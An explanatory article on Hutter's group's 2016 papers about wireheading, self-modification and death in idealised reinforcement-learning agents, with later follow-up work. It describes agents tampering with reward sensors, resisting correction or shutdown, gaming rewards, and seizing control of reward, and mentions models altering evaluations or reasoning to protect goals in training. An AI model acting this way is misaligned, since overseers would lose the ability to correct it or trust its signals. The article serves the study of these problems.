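# The Hutter group's AGI-16 papers on wireheading, self-modification and death in universal AI

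## The three papers and the theory of ideal agents behind them

The Hutter group's AGI-16 papers are three mathematical studies of how an ideally rational artificial agent would treat its reward signal, goals and survival. Researchers around Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, presented them in July 2016 at the ninth conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in New York. AGI means AI that can take on any kind of task. The papers belong to the part of AI safety research that studies very capable machines before anyone has built them, and they rely almost entirely on proofs.

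Hutter and Tom Everitt, then a doctoral student at ANU, co-wrote all three papers. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent that can rewrite its own program would have reason to change its goals. That paper grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of the local research meetings sponsored by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) addressed tampering with the reward signal and proposed an agent that treats reward as evidence about its goal. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) defined death for an artificial agent and worked out when such an agent would avoid it or seek it.

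The conference ran from 16 to 19 July, and the three papers fill the first 32 pages of its proceedings. The editors, Steunebrink, Wang and Goertzel (2016), report in *Artificial General Intelligence* that three reviewers read each of the 67 submissions and that the conference accepted 24 of them as long papers. Hutter records in his online publication list, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, that the self-modification paper won the Kurzweil Prize for Best AGI Paper. The field was small, and Hutter was one of the steering committee's two members. He also sat on the programme committee with Bill Hibbard and Laurent Orseau, whose earlier results the papers extend. The prize shows the work's standing in that community but doesn't measure how mainstream machine learning researchers received it.

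### Agents, histories and value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Textbook versions usually assume that the present state of the environment contains everything relevant to what happens next. Many also assume that the agent can always return to a situation it has left. General reinforcement learning, the framework of the self-modification and death papers, drops both assumptions. The agent may need to remember its whole past, and it can make mistakes it cannot undo, which any theory of death must allow for. The wireheading paper uses a much simpler setting, with one action and one reward.

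In the general model, the agent picks an action at each step, and the environment responds with a percept, which in the standard case consists of an observation and a reward. The *history* is the full record of actions and percepts so far. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, and in the theory the policy is the agent. Learning does not change a policy in this sense. Everitt and colleagues point out that Q-learning, a standard algorithm whose responses shift with experience, still follows a single fixed rule from histories to actions. Writers in this field say that an agent "believes" or "wants" something as shorthand for a part of the mathematics.

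The agent's *belief* is a function that takes a history and a next action and gives a probability for each possible next percept. Its *utility function* gives each history a number between 0 and 1. The value of a whole future is the sum of these numbers, discounted so that each step's weight is the previous step's multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, utility ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same utility now, and no future can be worth more than 10.

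The *value* of a policy is its discounted total utility, averaged over all the futures that the agent's belief allows. One can calculate it a step at a time, since the value of an action equals the expected utility at the next step plus γ times the value of the resulting history. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value after any history. Nearly every theorem in the self-modification and death papers concerns either which actions are optimal under some definition of value or how a belief changes as the history grows.

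### AIXI

This framework leaves open where the agent's belief comes from. Hutter's answer is AIXI, an ideal agent that starts with no specific knowledge of its surroundings and considers every environment that a computer could approximate from below (by a program that produces ever better lower estimates of the probabilities). AIXI predicts with a weighted mixture of all these environments:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν, h) · ν(e | h, a), summed over all environments ν

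Here h is the history, a is the action just taken and e is a possible next percept. Each environment ν assigns a probability to e, and w(ν, h) is the weight that AIXI gives to ν after h. Before any experience, this weight is 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments therefore start with more weight. AIXI then uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards environments that gave high probability to the percepts it received.

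Suppose environment A has a description ten bits shorter than environment B's. A starts with 1,024 times the weight of B. If B then assigns each percept the agent receives twice the probability that A does, the two have equal weight after ten steps. AIXI weights infinitely many environments this way and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. It is used as a standard, describing what an agent would do if it had unlimited computing power and a very general way of learning. Martin and colleagues compare it with a second ideal agent, AIμ, which knows the true environment from the start, so any difference in behaviour must come from AIXI having to learn. The mixture's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall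 as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying.

Only the paper on death proves theorems about AIXI by name. The self-modification results hold for any belief that meets certain conditions, and in the wireheading paper the designer supplies the probabilities. All three papers model an agent as a maximiser of expected value, so the important choice is what the agent maximises.

### Reward and utility

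AIXI maximises a reward received from outside. Everitt and Hutter use a chess player to explain why that is a weakness. The player gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent player will try to win, but one intelligent enough to understand its own sensors can do better by altering them so that they always report 1. If it expects to win 60 per cent of its games and lose the rest, its expected reward is 0.2 from honest play and 1 from altering the sensors.

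A utility agent judges the same options differently. Its utility function gives 1 to states of the world in which it has won on the board and −1 to states in which it has lost. Altering the sensors does nothing to the pieces, so it adds nothing to the agent's expected utility. Everitt and Hutter write the two designs as follows, with B for the agent's probabilities, s for the state of the world and r for the reward:

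Reward agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

Utility agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s)

The reward r does not appear in the second formula, so the utility agent has nothing to gain by inflating it. Everitt and Hutter compare the difference to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user the most pleasant delusions but cut off contact with the real world. Of the two agents, only the reward agent would enter the machine.

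The drawback of a utility function is that somebody has to write it. Reward is easy to use because a human supervisor only has to give more of it when the results please them. A utility function for a task such as making humans happy would have to define happiness. It would also have to take the agent's internal representation of the world as input, and designers may be unable to read that representation in a neural network. Everitt and Hutter also observe that some utility functions are unsafe because they would assign high utility to the tampering itself.

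"Utility" also has two slightly different meanings in these papers. It depends on the state of the world in the wireheading paper and on the history in the self-modification paper, where reward is the special case in which utility equals the last reward received. A function of the history depends on the world only through percepts, which may be false, but it can take into account the actions that made them false.

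### Claims the papers inherited

The oldest idea behind the papers is Steve Omohundro's argument, in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals. The system's present goal is more likely to be achieved if its future self still pursues it, so a change of goal looks like a loss when judged by the present one. The argument is informal and depends on two conditions. The agent must foresee how the change would affect its later behaviour, and it must judge the result by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues formalised the argument mathematically and arrived at their three agent designs by varying these conditions.

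Mark Ring and Orseau studied the problem through the agent's inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), they modelled agents of the AIXI type that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future. They gave these agents a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that lets the agent rewrite its own observations. A reward maximiser has a strong incentive to use it. This paper and a companion on self-modification and mortality won Orseau and Ring the AGI Conference's 2011 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize. The same circle of researchers was therefore already discussing all three of the 2016 topics five years earlier.

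Omohundro's claim that agents guard their goals is compatible with the delusion box, which agents use to cheat. A reward maximiser's goal is a high reward, and the delusion box provides it. By using the box, the agent abandons its designers' purpose, which was never part of its goal.

Hibbard responded in "Model-based Utility Functions" (2012) by defining utility over the agent's model of the environment, and Everitt and Hutter took their utility agent from him. Hibbard also proved a version of Omohundro's claim, showing that a certain kind of agent has an optimal policy under which it never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues considered this too weak for safety, because another optimal policy might modify the agent, and the agent has no reason to prefer one over the other. They wanted a result that covers every optimal policy.

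Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value" (2011) addressed the problem of writing the utility function by proposing value learning, in which the agent does not know its true utility function and has to infer it from evidence while trying to satisfy it. This seemed to combine the convenience of reward with the utility agent's concern for the actual state of the world. But the evidence also comes through sensors, and Everitt and Hutter warn that a value learner may prefer to alter the evidence until it points to a utility function that is easy to satisfy. They call earlier proposals of this kind either vulnerable to such tampering or "speculative or vague", and offer value reinforcement learning as a concrete alternative.

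### Altering the signal, altering oneself and ceasing to exist

Many writers use "wireheading" for any way in which an agent makes itself content without doing its job, but the 2016 papers use it only for subverting the reward or evidence that comes from the environment. A second chess player, from Everitt and colleagues, falls outside this narrower use. It plays by typing moves such as "Knight F3" into a text interface, and it discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Its percepts remain accurate but no longer affect its utility. If it had instead reprogrammed the chess software to report victories, its utility function would have stayed the same and its percepts would have been false. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem against changing the utility function does not cover reprogramming the software.

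Death differs from both because an agent can die, in the sense of Martin and colleagues, without having corrupted its signal or its goals. It receives no further percepts and so takes no further actions. The question is what value its decision rule assigns to that outcome.

The separation matters because solving one problem can leave the others unsolved. A chess-playing agent with a well-made utility function has no reason to falsify its sensors, but it may have good reason to stop its operators from switching it off, since it can't win games once it is off. It may also resist a correction to its utility function, even when the designers made a mistake in writing it.

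### What a theorem about a perfectly rational agent can show

A theorem of this kind shows what a design gives an agent reason to do. If falsifying the sensors has the highest value under the agent's own formula, the formula is at fault, and better planning will make the agent more likely to find the flaw. The theorem does not depend on the details of hardware or training, so the method is useful for studying machines before they are built. Everitt and colleagues defend it by arguing that agents approach perfect rationality as they become more intelligent.

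The defence is reasonable, but what is true of ideal agents may not hold for the weaker agents that approach them. The self-modification paper assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change to itself would do. Everitt and colleagues argue that their reassuring result carries over to weaker agents because these have fewer opportunities to modify themselves. But weaker agents are also worse at foreseeing the consequences, and the result depends on that foresight. Martin and colleagues are more cautious about their own theorems, writing that it would be "naive" to expect all agents to conform, since the agents in their proofs are incomputable and real ones may behave differently.

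The theorems apply even less directly to systems that learn their behaviour through training. They assume that an agent chooses the action with the highest expected value under a stated belief and goal, whereas training by reward adjusts a network so that behaviour which scored well becomes more frequent. Experiments are needed to determine whether the trained network represents its reward at all, plans to increase it, or pursues something else that happened to accompany reward during training. We therefore can't infer that a given trained system will tamper with its sensors from a proof that reward maximisers do. If another design provably has no reason to tamper, that result covers a real system only to the extent that the system follows the design.

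## A proof and a toy experiment on agents that tamper with their reward signal

In Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning, the agent uses reward as evidence and may take only actions that pass a test on its own beliefs. This restriction provides nearly all of the protection against reward tampering.

### The model

The agent takes one action, which leads to a state s of the world. A principal, the person or program that judges the agent, looks at the state and issues an *inner reward* equal to the state's true utility. The agent sees only an *observed reward* r, which is the result of applying a *delusion function* to the inner reward. If the agent's reward sensor works correctly, this function leaves the inner reward unchanged. If the agent has rewired the sensor to always report 1, the function turns every inner reward into 1. The delusion function is part of the state, so the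 agent's action can alter it.

The agent has two sets of beliefs, B about what will happen and C about what the principal wants. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in that state. C starts as a prior C(u) over a class of candidate utility functions, each of which predicts a single reward u(s) in each state s. C(r | s) is therefore the total weight of the candidates for which u(s) = r. When the agent observes a reward, it uses Bayes' rule to discard every candidate that predicted a different reward and rescale the weights of the rest.

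C is calculated as if the observed reward were the true one, whereas B includes what the agent knows about its sensors. Suppose the agent knows that its sensor is stuck at 1 in some state. Then B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1. If the agent considers three possible true rewards for that state equally likely, including 1, C assigns a reward of 1 a probability of only 1/3. Everitt and Hutter use this disagreement as their sign of tampering.

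### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

A value reinforcement learner scores an action by imagining each reward it might receive, updating its beliefs about utility, and judging the state by the updated beliefs:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s), summed over s, r and u

This looks like concern for the state of the world, but Everitt and Hutter prove in their Lemma 27 that it is ordinary reward maximisation. Once r has arrived, the only candidates left are those with u(s) = r, and their average is r however one weights them. The sum over u collapses to r, which leaves the reward agent's formula. The unconstrained learner therefore gains as much from faking evidence as a reward agent gains from faking reward. (The lemma needs at least one candidate that allows the reward in question, since otherwise Bayes' rule divides by zero.)

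### The constraint and Theorem 14

An action is *consistency-preserving* if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s the action might lead to. Everitt and Hutter assume that this equality holds in all honest states, so honest actions are consistency-preserving. They also assume that the agent always has at least one consistency-preserving action. A designer can check the condition by querying the agent's probabilities, without having to list the physical movements that would subvert a sensor or work out from a neural network's internal state whether the sensor is still honest.

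To derive Theorem 14, first group the terms of the value formula that involve r:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s) · [ Σ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) ]

The outer sum runs over s and u, and the sum in brackets over r. Bayes' rule gives C(u | s, r) = C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s), where C(r | s, u) is 1 if u(s) = r and 0 otherwise. For a permitted action B(r | s) equals C(r | s), so the two cancel and the bracket becomes Σ C(u) · C(r | s, u). Each candidate predicts exactly one reward, so this sum over r is simply C(u), and the value is:

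V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The agent no longer uses the observed reward to judge states. It judges them as one of Hibbard's utility agents would, with a utility function that is the average of the candidate utility functions, weighted by their priors.

The bracket is the agent's expected belief in u after the reward arrives, and the derivation shows that it equals the belief beforehand. Everitt and Hutter adapted the requirement that the two be equal from Stuart Armstrong's principle of "conservation of expected ethics". In their example, deciding to look inside a fridge should not change a person's belief about whether there is milk, although seeing milk should. A tampering agent is like someone who decides to look while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

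Lemma 27 still applies to permitted actions, so the constrained agent also maximises expected observed reward, but only among actions whose expected reward equals their expected utility. Everitt and Hutter accept this, and write that value reinforcement learning is useful only because it lets them define the constrained agent.

### A worked example, with a correction

In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess player can bring about a neutral position or a loss, and can also set its sensor however it likes. Both candidate utility functions give the neutral position 0. The true one, u₁, gives the loss −1, while the other, u₂, gives it 1. The agent's prior is 2/3 for u₁ and 1/3 for u₂.

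The unconstrained agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to 1. Only u₂ assigns a reward of 1 to a loss, so the agent becomes certain that u₂ is correct and values the loss at 1. It has altered the evidence to favour u₂, which was less likely to be the true goal but is easier to satisfy.

The constraint rules this out because the agent predicts an observed reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about utility imply that a loss should bring −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. The table shows the same check for other sensor settings.

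| Outcome and sensor | Rewards predicted by B | Rewards implied by C | Passes? | Expected observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, honest | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Neutral, stuck at 0 or signs swapped | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Loss, honest | −1 (2/3), 1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3), 1 (1/3) | Yes | −1/3 |
| Loss, stuck at 0 | 0 | −1 (2/3), 1 (1/3) | No | 0 |
| Loss, signs swapped | 1 (2/3), −1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3), 1 (1/3) | No | 1/3 |
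| Loss, stuck at 1 | 1 | −1 (2/3), 1 (1/3) | No | 1 |

The constrained agent compares 0 for the neutral position with −1/3 for the loss and chooses the neutral position, as its designers would want.

Everitt and Hutter mistakenly write that any action combined with a sensor stuck at 0, or with swapped signs, preserves consistency. By their own definition, this is true of the neutral position, where the reward is 0 anyway, but not of the loss. An agent built from the remark instead of the definition would again lose on purpose, because a loss with swapped signs has an expected reward of 1/3. The example's conclusion still stands, because the definition forbids that choice and the comparison of 0 with −1/3 needs only the two actions with the sensor left alone. If the two candidates had equal priors, swapping the signs would preserve consistency but gain the agent nothing.

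### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states. Each state combined one of five conditions of the outside world with one of four conditions of the sensor: accurate, sign-reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3. The ten candidate utility functions were built from constant, linear and sine terms, and simpler ones had more prior weight. An agent could go directly to any state.

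The reward agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent first inferred C from B to high precision, using two states that the experimenters knew to be honest. It then chose among the actions that passed the test. Under most settings, only honest states passed. Sign reversal usually failed because the prior was lopsided, as it fails for the loss in the chess example.

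The simulation confirms the algebra and shows that a program can carry out the test. It is weak evidence about harder problems, because the experimenters correctly told B what each sensor condition does and each agent made only one choice. Language-model agents that altered their own evaluations in 2026 are not a test of the theorem, because nobody had restricted them to consistency-preserving actions.

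### Where the guarantee could fail

The construction depends on C matching B in honest states, which the designer has to ensure. Everitt and Hutter sketch a method for a finite class of utility functions. The designer first finds some states known to be honest, perhaps by running the agent under supervision. Each state yields one equation per possible reward, which sets the probability B assigns to that reward equal to the total weight of the candidate functions that predict it. With enough equations, the designer can solve for the weights. The number of states needed is at least the number of candidates divided by the number of rewards, so the simulation, with ten candidates and seven rewards, needed two.

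One could also start from C and build B to match, but that requires a description of how every state distorts the reward. Everitt and Hutter concede that a designer with such a description would not need the constraint and could tell the agent to maximise the inner reward directly.

They leave open how much error the match can tolerate. For a single step, the error in the value formula is easy to bound, because a state's expected reward and expected utility differ by Σ (B(r | s) − C(r | s)) · r. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, moving one per cent of the probability from one reward to another changes the value by at most 0.02. The exact test is more sensitive to error. It requires strict equality, so a tiny mismatch makes honest actions fail too and could leave the agent with no permitted actions.

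The one-shot setting limits Theorem 14 more than it may seem, because the agent in its formula acts on its prior and never makes a second choice in which it could use what the reward taught it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover learning over time, which was the reason for using rewards. Everitt and Hutter put a sequential version first on their list of open questions. They considered the shortcut of building an agent that maximises the final formula directly and updates C between steps, but rejected it because such an agent would have a different goal at each step and so a reason to prevent its own learning.

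Another weak point is Assumption 15, which holds that the sensor works correctly unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. Everitt and Hutter need this to show that the agent learns the principal's true utility function, since Theorem 14 shows only that the agent has no motive to tamper. A sensor can break by accident, and someone else can interfere with it. The agent may also be indifferent, as it is between a working sensor and one stuck at 0 in the neutral position. They reply that tampering usually takes deliberate effort, which an agent without a motive will not make. They add that altering a signal can never make it more informative, so they expect the agent to prefer the unaltered one. That second argument needs the missing sequential version, because an agent that will not act again has no use for information.

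The theorem does not rule out candidate utility functions that assign utility to the tampering itself, because the state includes the sensor. Everitt and Hutter note that a function equal to the observed reward agrees with the evidence under every possible delusion, so no reward can be evidence against it. They prove that this problem does not arise if every candidate depends only on the world outside the sensor. For wider classes, they suggest that the problematic functions may have too little prior weight to matter. They also tentatively propose functions that add up utility over many small pieces of the state description, so that the sensor can affect only a small part of the total. The consistency test also offers some protection, since a sensor stuck at 1 passes only if every candidate with any weight gives that state a utility of 1.

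### Corrupted rewards without the helpful assumptions

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, dropped the idea that rewards go wrong only when an agent intends it. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In another, a real agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained on a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets while losing every race.

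In their model, the corrupt reward decision problem, each state has a true reward and a corruption function that turns it into the reward the agent observes. The agent moves through many states and always knows which one it is in. Its failure is measured by regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the facts from the start.

If corruption is unlimited, no agent can do well in every case. Every combination of true rewards and corruption has a counterpart in which each true reward x becomes 1 − x and the corruption changes so that the observations stay the same. An agent therefore behaves identically in both, and any reward it gains in one it loses in the other. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

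The more damaging result for value reinforcement learning holds even when the agent can reach every state and stay there, high rewards are common, and only a few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues compared a reward maximiser with a Bayesian agent that uses observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected *true* reward. They constructed problems in which both have a regret per step of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt, and concluded that using reward as evidence is "no magic bullet". With 100 such states, the regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The Bayesian agent settles on the state that looks best, and if that state is corrupt, nothing the agent observes elsewhere will reveal it.

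This does not contradict Theorem 14, because the Bayesian agent has no consistency constraint and does not know how observed reward relates to true reward. Everitt and Hutter had assumed in 2016 that the agent knows this relation, and the result shows how much their theorem depended on that assumption.

Everitt and colleagues offer two remedies. One is decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about the reward of a state while it is in a different state. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is good. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true rewards provided that it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, enough for a majority vote to give the right answer. Its average regret then falls to zero. They judge that stories about human values and careful laboratory evaluations could meet this condition,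 that watching a human act would often fail to meet it, and that ordinary rewards meet it only if there is no corruption.

When richer feedback is unavailable, they suggest quantilisation, Jessica Taylor's idea that the agent should pick at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. This makes it unlikely to land on a rare corrupt state. If 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, its regret is at most about 0.06 under the same generous conditions. They tested this in a grid world over 100 runs of a million steps, with one corrupt tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, the standard algorithm Q-learning observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 observed about the same reward but earned 0.77. With only one good tile, the same agent earned 0.05, so the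 remedy depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones.

### What became of the constraint

Everitt kept the constraint for a time, as one tool among several. Everitt and Hutter (2018) call it "corruption detection" in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, where the setting is sequential and a separate reward predictor learns from human data what to reward. The agent may follow a plan only if the probability the predictor assigns to each possible reward function now equals the expected value of the probability it will assign later. They prove that an agent under this rule has no direct incentive to corrupt the data, meaning that it is indifferent between two plans that lead to the same actions and observations and differ only in the data they feed the predictor.

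That supplies much of the missing sequential result, but the agent may still favour a data-corrupting plan for other reasons. The corrupted data may then lead the predictor to keep rewarding it, so Everitt and Hutter also call for decoupled feedback. They also worry that sometimes no plan will pass the test, because if the agent can already foresee what the predictor will learn from uncorrupted data, even that learning looks like a predictable shift in belief. They mention comparing each plan with a default one as a partial fix, and describe other designs that avoid the direct incentive without any test.

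The report now carries a notice that a later paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), supersedes it. The later paper's review of earlier work credits decoupled feedback and other methods but not the consistency constraint.

Hutter, meanwhile, returned to the problem of utility functions that value the signal itself. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an advanced agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. A large reward might mean that something in the world pleased us, or that sending the reward was itself what pleased us, and they argue that no observation can refute the second reading. An agent that adopts it has reason to take control of the reward. This problem is the main argument of the 2022 paper, but in 2016 it was a caveat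 in an appendix that small prior weights might resolve. Cohen and colleagues also raise concerns about several proposed remedies, including quantilisation, which Hutter had helped to analyse in 2017.

The argument is conditional, and the published abstract includes the qualifier "given a few assumptions". In a popular account for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter went further and wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Besides the ambiguity about goals, that conclusion requires that the agent be able to seize control of its reward and that its way of keeping that control be lethal to us.

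## Proofs about agents that can rewrite their own policy or goals

An agent that never tampers with its reward signal can still stop serving its designers' purpose by rewriting the goal it uses to judge outcomes. In the self-modification paper, Everitt and colleagues found that whether a perfectly rational agent is willing to do this depends on how its value formula treats the agent's future. They compared three formulas that look almost the same but lead to very different behaviour.

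### Actions that choose the next policy

In the standard model, an action affects only the environment. Everitt and colleagues add a second part to every action. In their policy-modification model, this part names the policy that will choose the next action. In their utility-modification model, it is the next utility function, and from then on the agent acts optimally for that function. An agent that always picks its present policy or utility function never modifies itself.

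The names could be computer programs, which an interpreter turns into policies. The model needs names because there are always more policies, which map histories to actions, than actions, so the actions can't include every policy. Some policies will have no name, but one can always add a name for an optimal policy.

The model covers accidental changes as well as deliberate edits to source code. For example, a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has changed its future policy. Modifying the policy is nearly equivalent to modifying the utility function, because every ordinary policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 whenever the last action was the one the policy prescribes.

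### Three ways to value a changed future

The three agents differ in which utility function they use to evaluate the future and which policy they expect to follow in it. In the formulas below, h is the history so far, and h′ is h extended by action a and the next percept. E is the average over possible percepts, and π is the present policy.

Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u_next(h′) + γ · V(h′, π) ]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ · V(h′, π) ]

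Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ · V(h′, π_next) ]

Q is the value of an action, and V is the value of following a policy from then on. The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then, while the ignorant and realistic agents use their current one throughout. Only the realistic agent expects the policy it has just chosen, π_next, to make its later decisions.

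Suppose a chess player finishes one game per step, gets a utility of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and wins 60 per cent of its games. With γ at 0.9, playing on unchanged has an expected value of 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. The player can also replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It would then have no reason to prefer good moves, so suppose it would win only 10 per cent of its games.

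| Agent | Utility function that judges | Policy expected to act | Value of no change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 6 | 1.5 |

The realistic agent gets 1.5 because the present game is unaffected and contributes 0.6, and the altered player's later games add 0.9, which is their total value of 1 after discounting.

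Theorem 14 generalises the hedonistic case. A policy that always installs a utility function that always equals 1 is optimal, since the agent receives 1 at every step and the discounted sum is 1/(1 − γ), the maximum possible. Making the agent foresee its altered policy does not help, because the result would still score highly under the altered utility function. Everitt and colleagues worry most that such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its delusion, which could make it hard to stop. They say it might instead be indifferent to being shut down, and leave open when each would happen.

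Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification and may therefore damage itself by accident. Suppose two policies differ only in which successor they name at one step. The ignorant formula calculates value as if the current policy will make all later decisions, whichever successor is named. Percepts and utilities do not depend on the name either, so the two policies have equal value. The agent may still know that it can modify itself, since a designer could give it an accurate model of the world and have it maximise this formula anyway.

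### Theorem 16 and its proof

Theorem 16 is the reassuring result. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, then after any sequence of percepts, its current policy chooses an action as good as the one the first policy would have chosen, judged by the original utility function.

The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose an agent that has acted optimally so far is about to name a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible percept. The agent's belief gives every percept a probability above zero, so this one bad response makes naming that successor worth less in expectation than naming the original policy. An optimal agent therefore names a successor that acts optimally at the next step, where the same argument applies.

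The agent may still change itself in harmless ways, such as becoming a faster program that plays equally well. Everitt and colleagues concede that a realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because they judge performance by the agent's own value formula. The theorem also shows that every later policy acts as well as the first.

Hibbard's earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), relied on the agent changing itself only when it has something to gain. Everitt and colleagues note that his result also holds for ignorant agents, which may ruin themselves when options are equally good. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

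The theorem's guarantee holds only along the path the agent actually takes. A later policy may act badly after histories that the agent's own choices would never produce. This is harmless in the model, where nothing else can move the agent off its path, but in practice a hardware fault or outside intervention could. The theorem also doesn't cover changes that somebody else makes to the agent.

The theorem also requires modification independence, which fails if, for example, an operator notices a rewrite and steps in, because the agent's percepts then depend on the rewrite. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption. They consider it an advantage that the utility function need not penalize self-modification, since a designer would find it hard to forbid harmful changes while permitting useful ones. They also assume that the agent knows what every modification would do,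 and call relaxing this assumption an important next step. The theorem also does not rule out wireheading.

### Agents that plan imperfectly

Theorem 16 assumes perfect optimisation, though Everitt et al. expected its guarantee to carry over to weaker agents. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) found that the guarantee can fail when agents make small planning errors.

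If an agent's first policy falls short of the best possible value by at most ε, its loss at a later step t can still be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), because a loss of δ at step t lowers the initial value by only γ^(t−1) · δ. This bound grows exponentially with t until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), at which point the agent can lose everything.

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, the agent's initial value is within one per cent of the maximum of 10. The agent could earn 1 at each of its first 44 steps, naming a new policy each time, and then switch to a policy that earns nothing for ever. The resulting loss is 0.097 when measured from the start, which is within the permitted error, but the full 10 when measured from step 45.

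The designers lose little if the discount reflects what they care about. Tětek and colleagues argue that designers are more likely to discount because planning far ahead takes too much computation, in which case they would care about step 45 as much as step 1. The contrast with an agent that can't modify itself depends on requiring that agent to stay within the limit ε after every history. If it only had to meet the limit at the start, it could also follow a fixed policy that performs well for 44 steps and is useless afterwards.

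Errors of knowledge are less dangerous. Self-modification does not increase the worst-case loss for an agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, belief or discount factor. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the utility function lowers the agent's value by at most 0.2 out of 10, and the same error in its probabilities lowers it by at most about 1.65, however long the agent runs. These are all worst cases. Tětek and colleagues note that agents with small planning errors won't necessarily do so badly, but they find the possibility of exponential decline worrying even if it is much slower. Their result still refutes the argument that Theorem 16 carries over to agents that are almost rational.

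They also dispute the theorem itself, arguing that it holds only "almost surely", meaning with probability 1 but possibly not in every case. The difference matters only after percepts to which the agent assigned zero probability. The definitions in both papers rule those out, so Theorem 16 holds as written.

### Corrigibility

Nate Soares and colleagues proposed the term corrigibility in 2015 for an agent's willingness to let its designers correct it or shut it down. The realistic agent lacks it. Suppose the chess player's designers decide that it should teach beginners, and that a good teacher would win one game in ten. Under the agent's present utility function, this change is worth 1.5 and no change is worth 6, the same values as when the new function was the constant 1. The agent can't distinguish a correction from a corruption, because it evaluates both by the goal its designers want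 to replace. Theorem 16 covers only changes the agent makes itself, but the same calculation gives it a reason to block changes by its designers.

Everitt and colleagues list two related problems. A realistic agent whose utility function changes with the evidence has a motive to stop its own learning, which is why Everitt and Hutter rejected such a design for value reinforcement learning. A realistic agent may also remove the mechanism that makes it explore. Designers often make an agent try actions that look inferior so that it can discover errors in its model of the world, but these trials usually lower expected utility according to the agent's current beliefs.

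*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describes a language model that sometimes reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape later models. When it does, it seems to be protecting goals it believes its developers want. This resembles the realistic agent's foresight, but it does not show that the model maximises a fixed utility function.

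### From realistic agents to reward tampering

Everitt developed the three designs further in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). He called the realistic agent "corruption aware" and a counterpart that overlooks changes to itself "corruption unaware". He and his colleagues changed the names again in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, revised 2021). There they ask when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning that tampering would be a means to more reward.

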